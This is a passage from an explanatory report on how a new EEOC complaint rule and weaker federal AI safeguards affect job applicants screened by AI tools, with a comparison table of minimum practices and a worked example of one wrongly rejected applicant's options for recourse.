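An applicant who suspects discrimination must, on most grounds, complain to the hiring agency before going to court. Under the existing procedure, the applicant normally contacts a counselor at the agency within 45 days. The next step is a formal complaint, according to SHRM, the association of HR professionals. An investigation follows, which should take no more than 180 days, and then either a hearing before an EEOC administrative judge or a decision by the agency.

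The EEOC is replacing that process. It approved a final rule in early December 2026 (Heckman, 2026, *EEOC approves final rule overhauling federal employees’ path to file discrimination complaints*). In August, it had proposed to end mandatory counseling, allow hearings only on appeal and only when it considers them necessary or efficient, and stop deciding class complaints. The old procedure applies until the rule takes effect.

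Dropping the counseling step will probably do applicants little harm. Agencies handled an average of 35,618 counseling matters a year from 2017 to 2021, and according to SHRM, only about 1% were settled through counseling.

The loss of hearings is more serious in a case about AI because, before a hearing, each side can demand documents from the other. An applicant might obtain a tool's test results or the instructions it received this way. Three members of Congress objected that the rule leaves the accused agency "to investigate and judge itself" (977 The Bay, *Federal Workforce Caucus Chairs Release Statement on New Trump Administration Rule*). The EEOC's chairwoman defended the rule by saying that agencies currently have to defend claims with "no plausible merit". That complaint is fair in some cases, but an applicant who doesn't know that AI scored the résumé may struggle to make even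 a sound claim look plausible.

A biased screening tool also suits a class complaint, because it applies the same method to thousands of people. The old class process worked badly. The EEOC said some cases had spent more than a decade on the initial question of whether they could proceed as a class, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Finalizes Strategic Plan And Proposes Overhaul Of Federal Sector Complaint Process* (2026). The proposal preserved class claims for federal court, where they can have large effects. In a 1981 settlement with Black and Hispanic applicants, for example, the government gave up a professional entrance exam across its agencies. But a court case requires lawyers and money, and *The Trump Administration Continues to Attack the Rights of Federal Workers* (2026), by former EEOC commissioners Feldblum and Samuels, criticizes the rule for making challenges more expensive.

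### The seven practices compared

The table lists each minimum practice next to the closest protection that applies when a use is not labeled high-impact. These protections include the conditions an agency must meet to claim OPM's exemption.

| Minimum practice | Nearest protection without the label | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Checks on veterans' preference and accessibility; validation of criteria; accuracy sampling for résumé screening | Part |
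| AI impact assessment | Privacy impact assessment, where required | Little; the independent reviewer and the signed acceptance of risk disappear |
| Ongoing monitoring | Periodic repetition of the five checks; a fresh look at the determination after major changes | Part |
| Training on the tool | None specific to the tool | Nothing |
| Human oversight | Independent review of each application | Most, but no fail-safe |
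| Human review and appeal | Reconsideration of eligibility; veterans' and discrimination complaints | Part, depending on who the applicant is |
| Feedback from users and the public | None | Nothing |

Human oversight is the one practice that may get stricter when a tool is no longer labeled high-impact. Vought required only oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", while Kupor expects an official to review the underlying record for each applicant. If an agency actually does these reviews, they give applicants valuable protection in place of the missing safeguards.

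When a use is not high-impact, the most important protection applicants lose is the AI impact assessment. A privacy assessment covers how an agency collects, uses and protects personal data, but it does not require the agency to check, before anyone applies, whether the model is good enough for its task. The remaining laws mostly protect applicants after a rejection, and only if the person affected notices a problem.

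Applicants could not have enforced the seven practices in court either. Vought wrote that M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public". The high-impact label makes the agency more likely to find a fault before it harms someone, but neither memo gives applicants a legal claim if the agency misses the fault.

### One wrongly rejected applicant

Suppose the HR specialist rejects the office manager from the earlier example without reaching page four of the résumé, which mentions negotiating supply contracts. The office manager receives a notice that they didn't meet the minimum qualifications, with no mention of AI.

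An applicant's best first step is to write to the HR office at once, cite the line and ask for reconsideration. This is free, and the applicant doesn't have to explain what caused the error. It may work if the office has not yet sent the manager the referral list. A corrected record helps much less once someone else has started the job.

If the HR office refuses, the next step depends on who the applicant is. A veteran with preference can go to the Department of Labor and argue that the agency failed to credit material experience. A 55-year-old applicant can file a discrimination complaint, but needs some evidence that age played a part, and a missed line on page four is not evidence of that. An applicant with a disability has a claim if the error is connected to the disability, for example because the tool could not read a résumé laid out for a screen reader. Any of them might be able to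 appeal to the Board if the error came from a practice that OPM administers or requires.

A 35-year-old with no military service, no disability and no sign of discrimination has almost no recourse after the HR office says no. Even if the agency should have labeled the use high-impact, this applicant cannot appeal its determination or demand the tool's error rate.

A Privacy Act request might eventually produce the summary with the missing line. The agency's next AI use case inventory might also list the tool, but agencies publish these inventories once a year, and a veteran has only 60 days to complain.
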